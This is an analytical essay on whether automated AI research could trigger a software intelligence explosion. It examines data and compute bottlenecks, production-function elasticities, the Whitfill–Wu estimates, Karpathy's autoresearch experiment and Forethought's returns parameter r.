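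A company that trains on a competitor's outputs saves compute because the competitor has already trained the teacher model. In Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Ho guesses that the saving is several-fold for broad ability and much larger for narrow skills. The smallest Qwen model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored 83.9% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with R1's 97.3%. On difficult science questions it scored only 33.8%, compared with R1's 71.5%, so judging by mathematics alone would greatly overestimate the saving.

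### Paying for practice

Reinforcement learning environments are practice settings, such as a copy of the Airbnb website, where a model attempts tasks. AI companies buy many of them and pay experts to write questions and show their reasoning. Millidge put the revenue of two suppliers, Scale AI and Surge AI, at around $1 billion each in 2025. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) warns that such revenues overstate how much expert work goes into frontier models, because they include the suppliers' margins and sales to other customers.

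Building training environments by hand can improve a model without a new algorithm or more chips. *The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) cites an account by the supplier Mechanize in which one engineer spends a week building an environment to fix one failure in a frontier model. If every new skill takes another week of work, this kind of progress stops soon after the spending does. Millidge sees the need for so much handmade material as a reason to expect human-level AI slightly later.

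Data production also takes a lot of compute. *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, in the online publication Transformer, mentions guesses that data production uses around 20% of AI companies' compute. The accounting should therefore include a separate term for data, but count any chips that a developer uses to make it under compute. Companies don't publish the figures that outsiders would need for this accounting.

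### Reasoning models

Some of the gain from post-training also comes from compute used after training, when reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 write out long chains of thought. Ho and Arden Berg estimated the size of this gain in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They fitted a curve linking the pre-training compute of OpenAI's GPT models to their benchmark scores, and used it to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. They then divided this by the compute of GPT-4o, which they assumed was o1's starting point, and got a gain of about 9-fold on difficult science questions. Across several benchmarks and pairs of models, the estimates ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central value of around 10-fold. The extra training probably added less than 20% to the compute.

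Ho and Berg could separate the effect of reasoning training from that of longer thinking only for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which can answer with or without an extended chain of thought. If this model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added, training and longer thinking contributed about equally, or roughly 3-fold each if the total was 10-fold. Extended thinking made the answers 10 to 20 times longer.

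That half of the gain moves compute from training to use. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes $6 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, and tripling the training compute would take another $1.2 \times 10^{25}$. Thinking for 5,000 more tokens takes about $10^{15}$ FLOP per answer. After 12 billion answers, or 12 days at a billion a day, the extra thinking has used as much compute as tripling the training compute would have added (ignoring that the larger model would also take more compute to run).

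Prices have followed a similar pattern. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold each year, but that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks required models that cost more to run.

The tenfold estimate is for one invention, so it doesn't give a yearly rate. Post-training would improve tenfold a year if developers found something as good every year, but only about 2.2-fold a year if they found one every three years. To measure a trend, researchers would need to know how much post-training compute many models used over several years, which companies rarely disclose. The main yearly figure that Ho found is 3-fold, an informal estimate that Anthropic gave without explanation. Earlier post-training methods usually gave gains of 5- to 30-fold, but often only on particular tasks.

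Overall capability scores can't fill this gap. *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*, from Epoch AI, dates the faster rise of Epoch's capabilities index to April 2024 and links it loosely to reasoning models and more reinforcement learning. But OpenAI released the first reasoning model about five months later, so something else may have contributed. Reasoning also brought essentially no improvement on about a tenth of the benchmarks that Ho and Berg examined, while the gains were larger in subjects such as mathematics, where a program can check the answer.

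### Whether data would slow automated research

If progress comes mainly from better data, a shortage of training compute may be less of an obstacle to a software intelligence explosion, in which automated research keeps accelerating AI progress on roughly fixed hardware. Ho suggests that better environments alone might be enough, though he doesn't know how far this could go. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* cites the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who says automated researchers could have found many of the past improvements in web text just by trying different collections.

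But automated researchers might run out of good data. Peter McIntyre, whose company builds environments for frontier laboratories, told Transformer that the work depends on a small number of human experts and that rushing it produces "slop". Tom Reed, a former researcher at the policy institute GovAI, argued, also in Transformer, that AI research involves many skills that nobody has recorded, such as running enormous computing clusters or judging which experiments are worthwhile. Even if every employee of the chip manufacturer TSMC wore a camera and narrated their work, he would expect the recording to take months and the first attempt to use it to fail. He thinks such delays could lengthen the takeoff by several years.

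Reed sets out a broader argument in his own essay:

1. Models become good at what they can practise.
2. For most work, the internet contains descriptions of the task and hardly any record of people doing it. Code is an exception, because the text is the work.
3. Learning more efficiently from data doesn't help if the data doesn't exist.
4. Simulation can't replace it, because an isolated AI system can't check its simulations against reality, and some facts, such as what customers prefer, emerge only when people act.

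The last step is the most controversial. Reed supports it with evidence from SWE-bench, a programming benchmark where human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that AI graders accept. But the argument is stronger for law or business than for AI research, because an AI laboratory can observe its own research and test whether a change has helped. Its automated researchers would therefore have real problems to practise on.

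Forethought relies on this access to argue against Reed's side of the dispute. It accepts that a lack of data could significantly delay when AI can do the research. But it argues that progress after that doesn't need ever more data, because better software also reduces the data needed for a given capability, and researchers can reuse the same data in many experiments. It expects two other problems to slow progress without stopping it from accelerating.

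The first problem is data quality. Developers now improve their data largely by drawing on what human experts know or have built. Once AI systems surpass those experts, they will have to produce better examples themselves, for instance by reasoning at length about each one, which uses scarce compute. The second problem is that AI systems may at first be worse at working with any replacement they invent for the transformer. Today's models understand the transformer partly because people have written millions of tutorials, discussions and programs about it, and no such material will exist for a new design.

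Forethought gives an example in which, without data problems, AI would take four months to go from human level to somewhat above it, and one more month to reach superintelligence. Data problems make each step 50% longer, at six months and a month and a half, but the second is still much faster than the first. Forethought would be surprised if a lack of data more than doubled the total time.

The example assumes that data problems slow every step by about the same proportion, because, Forethought argues, neither step can draw on a stock of human knowledge. But if data problems made the second step take seven times as long, it would last seven months, and progress would be slowing down. That could happen if each generation's work were much harder to check than the last. Progress might instead speed up once AI is past the level of the best experts. Forethought notes that data may already be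 getting harder to improve as it approaches that level, in which case past trends already include the slowdown.

A reader of Forethought's essay raised a different objection, that acceleration may be impossible until AI systems can learn from about as few examples as people do, because good research judgement has to keep up with a changing field. Forethought accepts that AI will probably still be weak at learning from few examples when it first matches human researchers overall, but expects its large advantages in speed and numbers to compensate. Forethought also expects automated researchers to find better ways for AI to learn.

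Those methods would then have to work outside AI research. Forethought's main evidence is that learning algorithms transfer much better than trained networks. The AlphaZero algorithm learned both chess and Go, although a network trained on chess can't play Go. If 1,000 people in a job recorded their work for four months, an AI system would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. Reed doubts that isolated researchers could tell which learning algorithm was best without a varied set of real problems. Forethought would test each algorithm on very different digital tasks and a few real ones.

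Part of the disagreement could be tested now, because developers in many fields already use data close to the level of the best human experts. Forethought observes that if software progress in those fields hasn't slowed, the loss of human examples probably matters little. However, it calls this only plausible and gives no measurements by field.

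## Experiment compute as a limit on automated research

Even with all the data they needed, automated researchers would still have to find out which of their ideas work. In AI research this usually means training a model and measuring the result, which takes chips. Sceptics of fast progress on fixed hardware argue as follows:

1. Finding better methods takes experiments, because theory rarely shows in advance whether a change will help.
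2. Useful experiments take a lot of compute.
3. Automation multiplies the researchers but not the chips.
4. More thinking can replace only a limited amount of experimenting.
5. Software progress therefore speeds up far less than research labour grows.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, 2025), Tom Davidson calls the compute bottleneck the best objection to a software intelligence explosion, but argues against it. Sceptics, he writes, can add that ideas get harder to find, so once automated researchers had made their experiments as efficient as possible, the same number of experiments would bring less and less progress.

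### What laboratories spend on experiments

AI companies think experiments are worth paying for, since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's spending on research and development compute in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites similar proportions for OLMo 3, a family of open models, but adds that outsiders don't know how the experiment compute is used. Some of it may go to producing data rather than testing ideas.

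If the high cost comes from exploration, companies that can copy the leaders should need less exploration. Denain and Wu looked for this pattern. MiniMax fits it, but Z.ai does not clearly fit. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share for final runs also falls to about 12%, close to OpenAI's, although Denain and Wu consider that figure too low. Three companies are not enough to settle the question.

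A large experiment budget doesn't prove that experiments limit progress. It suggests that, with today's mix of people and chips, another dollar of compute is about as useful as another dollar of salary. It is weak evidence of how much experiments would limit a laboratory with a hundred times as many researchers.

Automated researchers would compete with their own experiments for chips. This may not matter much, since AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that a leading company would use only 5–10% of its compute to run AI systems for research and 35% for their experiments. The number of chips would also grow, as OpenAI's compute budget for 2026 is about three times that for 2025. But a threefold increase in chips is small next to a hundredfold increase in researchers, so a shortage of compute for experiments could still limit research.

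### Why small experiments can mislead

A fixed stock of chips limits automated research mainly because small experiments can mislead. Many ideas fail when researchers scale them up, as Alex Paino of the GPT-4.5 team warned. Anson Ho, who quotes Paino in his essay for Epoch AI, also gives examples of methods that may look useless in small experiments but help larger models. Training on human feedback and training models to reason would plausibly have been a waste of time with a model as small as GPT-2, though both probably became very important for models the size of GPT-4. A laboratory that could run only small experiments might have dropped both methods.

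OpenAI prepared for GPT-4.5 with what a member of its team called "a number of very large de-risking runs", according to *GPT 4.5*, a set of notes on a talk by the people who trained it. The team also described a crash that occurred only once every hundred or thousand training steps, which a short test could easily miss. Experiment compute probably influenced GPT-5 too. Epoch AI thinks that putting a model the size of GPT-4.5 through the new kind of post-training would have taken too much time or too much experiment compute.

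This is testimony from experienced people, but nobody has published figures on how often a small test gives the wrong answer. However, OpenAI's accurate prediction of GPT-4's loss shows that small runs can reveal how one recipe will scale. Researchers could train each new idea at several small sizes and see whether its advantage grows or shrinks. That takes more compute than a single small test, but far less than a large one. This approach wouldn't help with methods that depend on an ability small models lack altogether.

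### The production function

How far thinking can replace experiments is the main point of dispute. Economists describe this kind of trade-off with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

$$Y = \left[\alpha K^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)L^{\rho}\right]^{1/\rho} \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

Here $Y$ is the pace of software progress, $K$ is experiment compute and $L$ is research labour, all measured relative to today. The weight $\alpha$ measures how important compute is, and $\sigma$ is the elasticity of substitution. When $\sigma$ is 1, the formula becomes $Y = K^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$.

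Suppose compute stays at 1, labour rises to 100 and the weights are equal. With an elasticity of 0.5, $\rho$ is $-1$ and progress speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{0.5 + 0.5/100} \approx 2$$

With an elasticity of 1, the factor is $\sqrt{100} = 10$. With an elasticity of 2, it is $(0.5 + 0.5\sqrt{100})^2 \approx 30$. With an elasticity below 1, the factor has a ceiling, however much labour is added. At 0.5 the ceiling is 2, and the hundredfold increase already achieves nearly all the possible gain.

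Equal weights may overstate labour's importance. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that researchers' pay is around a third of the cost of training models. If the elasticity is near 1 and companies spend efficiently, compute's weight should equal its share of spending, or about two-thirds.

| Elasticity | Speed-up from 100× labour, equal weights | Ceiling, equal weights | Speed-up from 100× labour, compute weighted two-thirds |
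|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0× | 2× | 1.5× |
| 0.71 | 3.9× | 5.7× | 2.3× |
| 0.83 | 6.0× | 32× | 3.1× |
| 1 | 10× | none | 4.6× |
| 2 | 30× | none | 16× |

According to Forethought, economists' estimates of the elasticity of substitution between labor and capital in other parts of the economy range from about 0.45 to 0.87. Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 for American manufacturing to argue that a software explosion would soon stall. With equal weights on research labor and compute, that value would limit progress to about 6 times today's pace.

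Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible, and one below 30 doubtful, after talking with AI researchers about what they could do with unlimited amounts of good thinking. He thinks the elasticity is most likely between 0.83 and 1, and gives several reasons for not relying on the manufacturing figures:

- The studies usually cover cases where the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold. Automated research could change it by many orders of magnitude.
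- They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Eight AI researchers who answered a survey guessed that raising every colleague to the level of the best would make progress 6 times as fast (their median answer).
- Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, possibly because businesses reorganise to use whatever they have plenty of. AI systems that think fast could reorganise in days or weeks.
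- A washing-machine factory has no equivalent of running a smaller experiment.

These are good reasons to distrust the manufacturing figures, but they don't provide a better estimate. Optimists also have to extrapolate far beyond the data. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) warns that such models may not hold for extremely large amounts of research labour.

Davidson also says that his range makes little difference until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude. But I get a sizeable difference from the formula well before that. A thousandfold increase in labour speeds progress up 10-fold at an elasticity of 0.83 and 32-fold at 1.

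The two sides disagree less about the odds than about the argument. Davidson gives a 10–40% chance of five orders of magnitude of software progress within a year on fixed hardware, a range that includes Ho's estimate of roughly 15%.

### Two estimates from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity in AI research itself. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, covering staff numbers, wages, the rental price of chips and training compute.

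Chips became much cheaper over this period relative to researchers. If companies responded by using far more compute per person, the two inputs are probably easy to exchange. For a company that keeps its costs as low as possible, the production function implies

$$\ln\frac{K}{H} = \sigma\,\ln\frac{w}{r} + \text{constant}$$

where $H$ is the number of staff, $w$ the wage and $r$ the price of compute. The slope of the line is the elasticity. Whitfill and Wu estimated it at 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour should replace compute easily.

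They then changed one assumption. Perhaps researchers need experiments close to the size of the largest models, and not just compute. The number of these is

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{research}}}{K_{\text{training}}}$$

where $x$ allows for learning from smaller tests. If tests at a thousandth of full size are good enough, $x$ is 1,000. This version gave an elasticity of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the result is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers add nothing unless the number of experiments grows with them.

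The two versions give different results because the price of compute fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If a FLOP becomes ten times cheaper while the largest training run grows a hundredfold, an experiment as large as that run costs ten times as much. Wages made up a falling share of the companies' research costs over the period. If the price that matters is that of compute, this means companies were replacing labour with compute, whereas if it is that of a large experiment, it means companies kept paying for experiments because researchers couldn't do without them.

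Whitfill and Wu don't choose between the two versions. The data for the first are better, but if that version were right, accounting for training compute shouldn't have changed the answer, and the answer changed completely.

The biggest weakness is that Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They assumed, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024, that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. Wu's later work with Denain implies that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on its other research and development compute as on final runs that year. An error in the ratio wouldn't affect the elasticity if the true ratio had stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. The assumption also holds the number of large experiments constant, although that is the input the second version should measure. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge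 that this estimate "could be badly wrong".

The high estimate is also less stable than it looks. It stayed between about 1.5 and 2.8 in most of Whitfill and Wu's checks, but a different way of calculating compute prices lowered it to 0.89. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar. However, an elasticity of 0.89 is below the threshold of 1, and with equal weights it implies a ceiling of about 330 times today's pace.

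Later papers have mostly avoided the problem. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, which Whitfill and Wu helped write, argues that nobody yet knows the form of the production function, because it depends on how much research benefits from extra intelligence and how AI systems differ from people. It asks companies to publish their experiment spending by field and over time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labour replaces human labour but leaves out experiment compute by design, so it can't show whether a shortage of experiments would stop an intelligence explosion.

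### Getting more from each chip

Automated researchers might choose their experiments better than people do. They could also think longer about each one and stop it as soon as the answer was clear. *TasteVal* (2026) tests this skill. An AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate agent writes the code. The system has to get the best score it can with 40 hours on one H100 chip. At 40% of the chip's peak speed, that is about $6 \times 10^{19}$ FLOP, or roughly a ten-millionth of the estimate for Grok 4's training run. The test can therefore measure how well AI systems use a small amount of compute compared with experts, but not whether the choices of either would work at full scale.

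Better engineering would also allow more experiments on the same chips. According to Denain and Wu, experiments leave chips idle because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. For pre-training, they assume that companies get 15–35% of their chips' theoretical speed. A laboratory that raised its experiments from 15% to 35% could run 2.3 times as many, but it could make this gain only once.

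A laboratory can run many more experiments if each one is smaller. With nine times the compute of its largest training run, it can do 900 tests at 1% of full size, or 9,000 at 0.1%. If automated researchers learned to get the same information from the smaller tests, they would have ten times as many experiments without new chips. However, some innovations bring a greater benefit as compute grows, so a test at 0.1% may be too small to show the advantage that researchers are looking for.

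Davidson's most important reply is that software progress reduces the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. Research labour and the number of experiments can then both grow on the same chips, so it is wrong to argue that one of them is fixed.

A sceptic can answer that only experiments near the size of the largest run matter, and that better algorithms don't allow more of them, because a laboratory will also use those algorithms to improve its largest model. Davidson replies that this argument implies algorithmic progress should have slowed over the past ten years. In that time the largest training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the world could run fewer and fewer experiments of nearly that size, but progress didn't slow down.

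This is good evidence against the extreme case in which extra researchers are useless without more large experiments, but weaker evidence against a moderate bottleneck. Leading companies took a growing share of the world's chips, so the number of near-full-size experiments they could run fell less than the world total suggests. The trend may also have reversed recently. OpenAI's spending on research and development compute nearly doubled in 2025 while its training runs probably shrank, so it could probably run more near-full-size experiments than before. Capabilities were improving unusually fast during the same period.

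### Autoresearch

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy published a small example of automated experimenting, which he called "autoresearch". He had an AI coding agent look for ways to train a small language model faster. Fortune (2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, the improvements made a larger but still fairly small model 11% faster to train.

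gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), which summarises Karpathy's post, gives more detail. The agent worked on a model with 12 layers, which Karpathy had already tuned carefully by hand. The improvements added up, and they still helped in a model with 24 layers. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell from 2.02 hours to 1.80, a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.12-fold.

So an agent can find real improvements that an expert has missed, and some findings from small experiments carry over to a larger model. Retesting the changes on the larger model matters because anyone who tries 700 changes will find a few that seem to help by chance. Karpathy later reported that a second round had cut the time to 1.65 hours. The agent wrote some new architecture code in that round, but Karpathy had told it to look for ideas in another open project, so people deserve part of the credit.

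The gains were modest, averaging about 0.6% per improvement, and Karpathy kept nothing from 97% of the experiments. Improving software threefold in a year would take nearly ten 1.12-fold gains that all work together.

A model with twice as many layers is also still far smaller than a frontier model. In Sanderson and colleagues' experiments, roughly doubling the size of the model halved the combined gain from three methods. Karpathy's 20 improvements may hold up better at larger scales, but his experiment can't show whether they do.

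A company could not simply repeat Autoresearch at a larger scale. Trying 700 changes, each at 1% of the size of a full training run, would take seven times the compute of that run. Autoresearch needed little compute because its target model was tiny, so it gives little guidance on how much automated researchers could learn about frontier models from the experiments they would have enough compute to run.

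### From researcher productivity to the pace of progress

People often report how much more productive AI makes researchers, but the pace of progress changes by a different amount. Converting the productivity gain into a change in the pace of progress takes three steps.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* models growth in research effort as the average growth of its inputs, weighted by what companies spend on each. If labour accounts for a third of the spending, making researchers 3% more productive adds about 1% to research effort. For larger changes, the result also depends on the elasticity of substitution in the production function. Doubling productivity raises research effort by 20% if the elasticity is 0.5, 26% if it is 1 and 30% if it is 2. Because these results are so similar, one can infer almost nothing about the elasticity from today's productivity gains. The differences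 are much larger for a hundredfold increase in labour, which raises research effort 1.5-fold at an elasticity of 0.5 and 16-fold at an elasticity of 2.

Doubling research effort less than doubles the pace of software progress, because researchers who work in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Models usually represent this with an exponent on effort that is below 1. If the exponent is 0.7, a 26% increase in effort makes software progress about 18% faster.

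Finally, software is only one source of AI progress. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* attributes half of that progress to software, so six years of software progress in one year would amount to three years of overall progress if compute stayed constant. If compute instead keeps growing as before, speeding up software progress by 18% speeds up overall progress by about 9%. Doubling every researcher's productivity would therefore have a fairly small effect.

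Now suppose that automation multiplies research labour by 100 and the stock of chips stops growing:

| Elasticity | Research effort | Pace of software progress | Pace of overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5× | 1.3× | 0.7× |
| 1 | 4.6× | 2.9× | 1.5× |
| 2 | 16× | 7.0× | 3.5× |

With the lowest elasticity, AI would improve more slowly than it does today, even with a hundred times as much research labour, because faster software progress wouldn't make up for the missing growth in compute. These figures give only the pace just after automation and leave out any further gains as the automated researchers improve themselves and reduce the compute their experiments need.

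## Returns to research effort and self-sustaining acceleration

Those further gains could come faster and faster, or they could dwindle. The British mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design even better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* quotes Good and objects that the explosion may not follow if each improvement is harder to find than the last.

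Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, describe a software intelligence explosion in which better software provides more research labour on the same chips, and that labour improves the software further. But researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first, so later ones are harder. Progress keeps accelerating only if the added labour more than makes up for the added difficulty, and the parameter $r$ measures whether it does.

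### The threshold

Let $Q$ be all the research done so far and $A$ the efficiency of software, both relative to a starting date. The model assumes that

$$A = Q^{r}$$

Doubling cumulative research therefore multiplies efficiency by $2^r$, and doubling efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much cumulative research.

Now let automated researchers do all the work on a fixed stock of chips, so that research labour grows in proportion to $A$. Each doubling of efficiency takes $2^{1/r}$ times as much research as the previous doubling, but twice as many researchers are working on it. The time it takes changes by a factor of

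$$\frac{T_{\text{next}}}{T} = \frac{2^{1/r}}{2} = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

Progress accelerates only when $r$ is greater than 1. If $r$ is 0.5, twice as many researchers must do four times as much research for the next doubling, so it takes twice as long. If $r$ is 1, every doubling takes the same time. If $r$ is 2, the next doubling needs only 1.41 times as much research and takes 0.71 times as long.

After $n$ doublings the pace has changed by a factor of $2^{n(1-1/r)}$. Setting this equal to 2 gives

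$$n = \frac{r}{r-1}$$

With an $r$ of 1.25, the pace of progress doubles after five doublings of software efficiency, a 32-fold improvement. If $r$ never changed, each doubling would take less time than the last, and efficiency would reach infinity after about 7.7 times the length of the first doubling.

This formula assumes that twice as many researchers get twice as much useful work done. Davidson and Tom Houlden, in a later simulation for Forethought, are much less optimistic. To allow for duplicated work and scarce experiment compute, they assume that doubling research labour raises the pace by a factor of $2^p$, with $p$ at 0.3, or by about 23%. The pace then takes $1/p$ times as many software doublings to double:

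| $r$ | Doublings until the pace doubles, simple formula | The same with $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | pace halves after 4 | pace halves after 13 |
| 1 | pace stays constant | pace stays constant |
| 1.2 | 6 | 20 |
| 1.25 | 5 | 17 |
| 2 | 2 | 6.7 |
| 2.5 | 1.7 | 5.6 |

Davidson and Houlden also get roughly five doublings, but from an $r$ of 2.5 and a $p$ of 0.3.

Software can't improve forever, so their simulation lowers $r$ by a constant amount with each doubling until it reaches zero at a ceiling. They put the ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above the software that first automates AI research. With their median values, $r$ starts at 1.2 and drops below 1 after about eight doublings. By the simulation's formula, the pace rises by only about 16% in that time. The median assumption is also that automation makes software progress 8 times as fast at the outset, so in a typical run this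 first jump speeds up progress far more than the later acceleration does.

### Estimating r

If efficiency equals cumulative research to the power $r$, then $r$ is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of cumulative research. When research effort has been growing at a steady rate for a long time, cumulative research grows at the same rate, so

$$r \approx \frac{\text{growth rate of software efficiency}}{\text{growth rate of research effort}}$$

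Eth and Davidson estimated the numerator of $r$ from the speed of software progress in several areas of machine learning and computer science, and the denominator from the growth in the number of researchers. They concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing, which puts $r$ above 1.

Estimates differ a lot from one area to another. Those from Epoch AI that Davidson and Houlden cite range from 0.8 for chess programs to 3.5 for general problem solvers, with linear programming at 1.1 and image recognition at 1.4. They consider the image-recognition data the best and start from there:

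| Adjustment | Change | Median $r$ |
|---|---|---|
| Training efficiency in image recognition | | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes models more capable, not just cheaper | ×2 | 2.8 |
| Post-training adds further gains | ×1.45 | 4 |
| Experiment compute stops growing | ×0.75 | 3 |
| The scale of the hardware stops growing | ×9/16 | 1.7 |
| Returns get worse before AI automates research | −0.5 | 1.2 |

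Most of these factors are judgements. For the first adjustment, small machine-learning experiments suggested a factor of about 1.7 and studies of human productivity about 2.5, and Davidson and Houlden chose 2. Without this adjustment the final figure would be 0.6, and without the reduction for hardware scale it would be about 2.1, so a single disputed step can determine whether the model predicts acceleration or a slowdown.

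Davidson and Houlden use a range for $r$ of 0.4 to 3.6, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale. About 58% of that range lies above 1, which is the basis for their estimate that progress would "probably (~60%)" accelerate. The simulation as a whole gives a probability of about 60% that software alone would compress at least three years of AI progress into one year, and about 20% that it would compress at least ten. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and don't put much faith in the specific numbers.

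### Faster progress, and the part that compute played

In his essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho gives one reason to think published estimates of $r$ are too low and another to think they are too high.

They may be too low because some of them assume that software efficiency triples each year. Ho's own best guess is a tenfold gain. If research effort also triples each year, then $r$ rises from

$$\frac{\ln 3}{\ln 3} = 1 \qquad\text{to}\qquad \frac{\ln 10}{\ln 3} \approx 2.1$$

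Ho expects the correction to raise $r$ "several-fold", but in this calculation $r$ only about doubles, because it depends on the logarithm of the yearly gain. He also doesn't know how fast software was improving before the recent growth of post-training. If the tenfold rate is new, it shouldn't be compared with the growth of research effort over an earlier period. We also can't simply double Davidson and Houlden's 1.2, because they already made an adjustment for post-training.

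Estimates of the returns to research effort may be too high. Some methods help more at larger scale, so growth in training compute made them more valuable, but the usual calculation counts the whole gain as the result of research. With a roughly fixed stock of chips, the part of the gain that came from growing compute would not occur.

This could be a large correction. According to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Gundlach and colleagues' results imply that pre-training efficiency improved 2.5-fold a year at frontier scale but only 1.5-fold at small scale. Multiplying $r$ by the ratio of the logarithms of these two factors, about 0.44, would lower it from 2.1 to about 0.9 and more than cancel the increase from Ho's faster rate of progress. This is only a rough guide, because a frontier company with a fixed stock of chips would still be training at large scale.

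An appendix to the same paper describes an extreme case, in which capability $C$ depends on algorithms $A$ and training compute $T$ as

$$C = \min(A, T)\cdot T$$

Better algorithms help here until $A$ reaches $T$, then add nothing until compute increases. If AI worked like this, no value of $r$ could keep capabilities accelerating on fixed chips. The real relationship is surely less extreme, but the example shows that a high $r$ estimated while compute was growing doesn't guarantee an explosion once compute stops growing.

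After weighing both corrections, Ho thinks a software intelligence explosion is less likely than he did before, but he doesn't think the bottlenecks are strong enough to rule it out.

### Davidson's reply

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates $r$ but argues that the effect is probably small. Its size depends on how much compute grows between the discovery of a method and the measurement of its benefit. In one of his examples, mixture of experts gives a 1.1-fold gain when researchers discover it and a 4-fold gain after training runs have grown a thousandfold. Using the later figure greatly overstates the gain the discovery would give on fixed chips.

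Davidson guesses that AI companies compare their methods over much shorter periods. He illustrates this with invented figures:

1. In 2025 a company trains its best model with $10^{25}$ FLOP. In 2026 it trains a new one with better methods and $3 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.
2. From the scaling curve for its 2025 methods, the company calculates that they would have needed $10^{26}$ FLOP to match the new model. The usual calculation gives a gain of $10^{26}/(3 \times 10^{25})$, or about 3.3-fold.
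3. To remove the effect of growing compute, the company looks at how the 2026 methods perform with only $10^{25}$ FLOP. The 2025 methods would need $2.5 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP to match that smaller model, so the gain is 2.5-fold.

Since $r$ depends on logarithms, the correction multiplies it by $\ln 2.5/\ln 3.3$, or about 0.76. This reduction is modest next to the uncertainty in $r$, but it takes Forethought's median from 1.2 to 0.9, which is below the threshold.

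It is unclear whether to apply that reduction to the median, because Davidson and Houlden had already cut $r$ from 3 to 1.7 to allow for hardware that stops growing. They reasoned that researchers had been finding easy improvements at each new scale. Ho makes the slightly different point that the same improvement becomes more valuable at a larger scale, but the two arguments overlap. If Davidson's factor of 0.76 replaces the earlier cut, the median rises to about 1.6. With the same relative width, the share of the range above 1 would be about 46% if both reductions apply and 72% if the factor replaces the earlier cut.

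Yearly comparisons remove most of the bias that Ho describes. Once both the old and the new recipe include mixture of experts, any later growth in its benefit no longer counts as progress. However, this applies only to figures that companies calculate from yearly comparisons. Davidson guesses that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from such calculations. The published estimate of threefold progress in pre-training is based on models from about a decade in which compute grew enormously, so it may need a much larger correction.

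Davidson's calculation takes the 2026 methods as given and estimates how well they work with less compute. The company might not have found those methods if its experiments and training runs had stayed the same size, and the calculation can't show whether it would have.

### Data that would help to settle it

The most useful unpublished data would be the two measurements in Davidson's example: how well each year's methods perform with the previous year's compute, and the scaling curve of the previous year's methods. Davidson wants AI companies to publish them. The companies probably have much of this data already, since they test new recipes on smaller models before a full training run. Several years of this data, with comparisons at more than one scale, would show how much of the measured progress depended on growing compute.

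To calculate $r$, outsiders would also need to know how fast research effort has grown. Besides experiment spending, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* asks companies for their spending on researchers and on the compute that runs AI systems for research. There are no public data on the last of these. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal use of coding models had grown 100-fold in six months, but it did not report the share itself. If that share is now large, research effort has been growing much faster than staff numbers suggest, and $r$ is lower than it looks unless software progress has sped up as well.

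### How strong the loop is now

Forethought's condition applies once AI does all the research. Tom Cunningham of METR and eight co-authors ask in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* whether the feedback is already strong enough for AI progress to accelerate without any growth in human labour or training compute. They call this self-sustaining acceleration. They multiply three numbers, and the product has to be greater than 1:

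- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has grown about threefold a year, as have staff and AI chips, so they set the return at $\ln 3/\ln 3 = 1$.
- **The gain in capability from better algorithms.** They assume that better algorithms raise capability as much as an equal increase in training compute. In Epoch AI's data, a doubling of compute goes with a rise of about 4.5 points on the ECI. In logarithmic units the number is 6.5.
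- **The gain in research effort from better AI.** For this they have almost no direct evidence, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

The condition requires each ECI point to raise research effort by $1/6.5$, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so the condition would have been met if switching to the newer model had raised Anthropic's research output by 15%.

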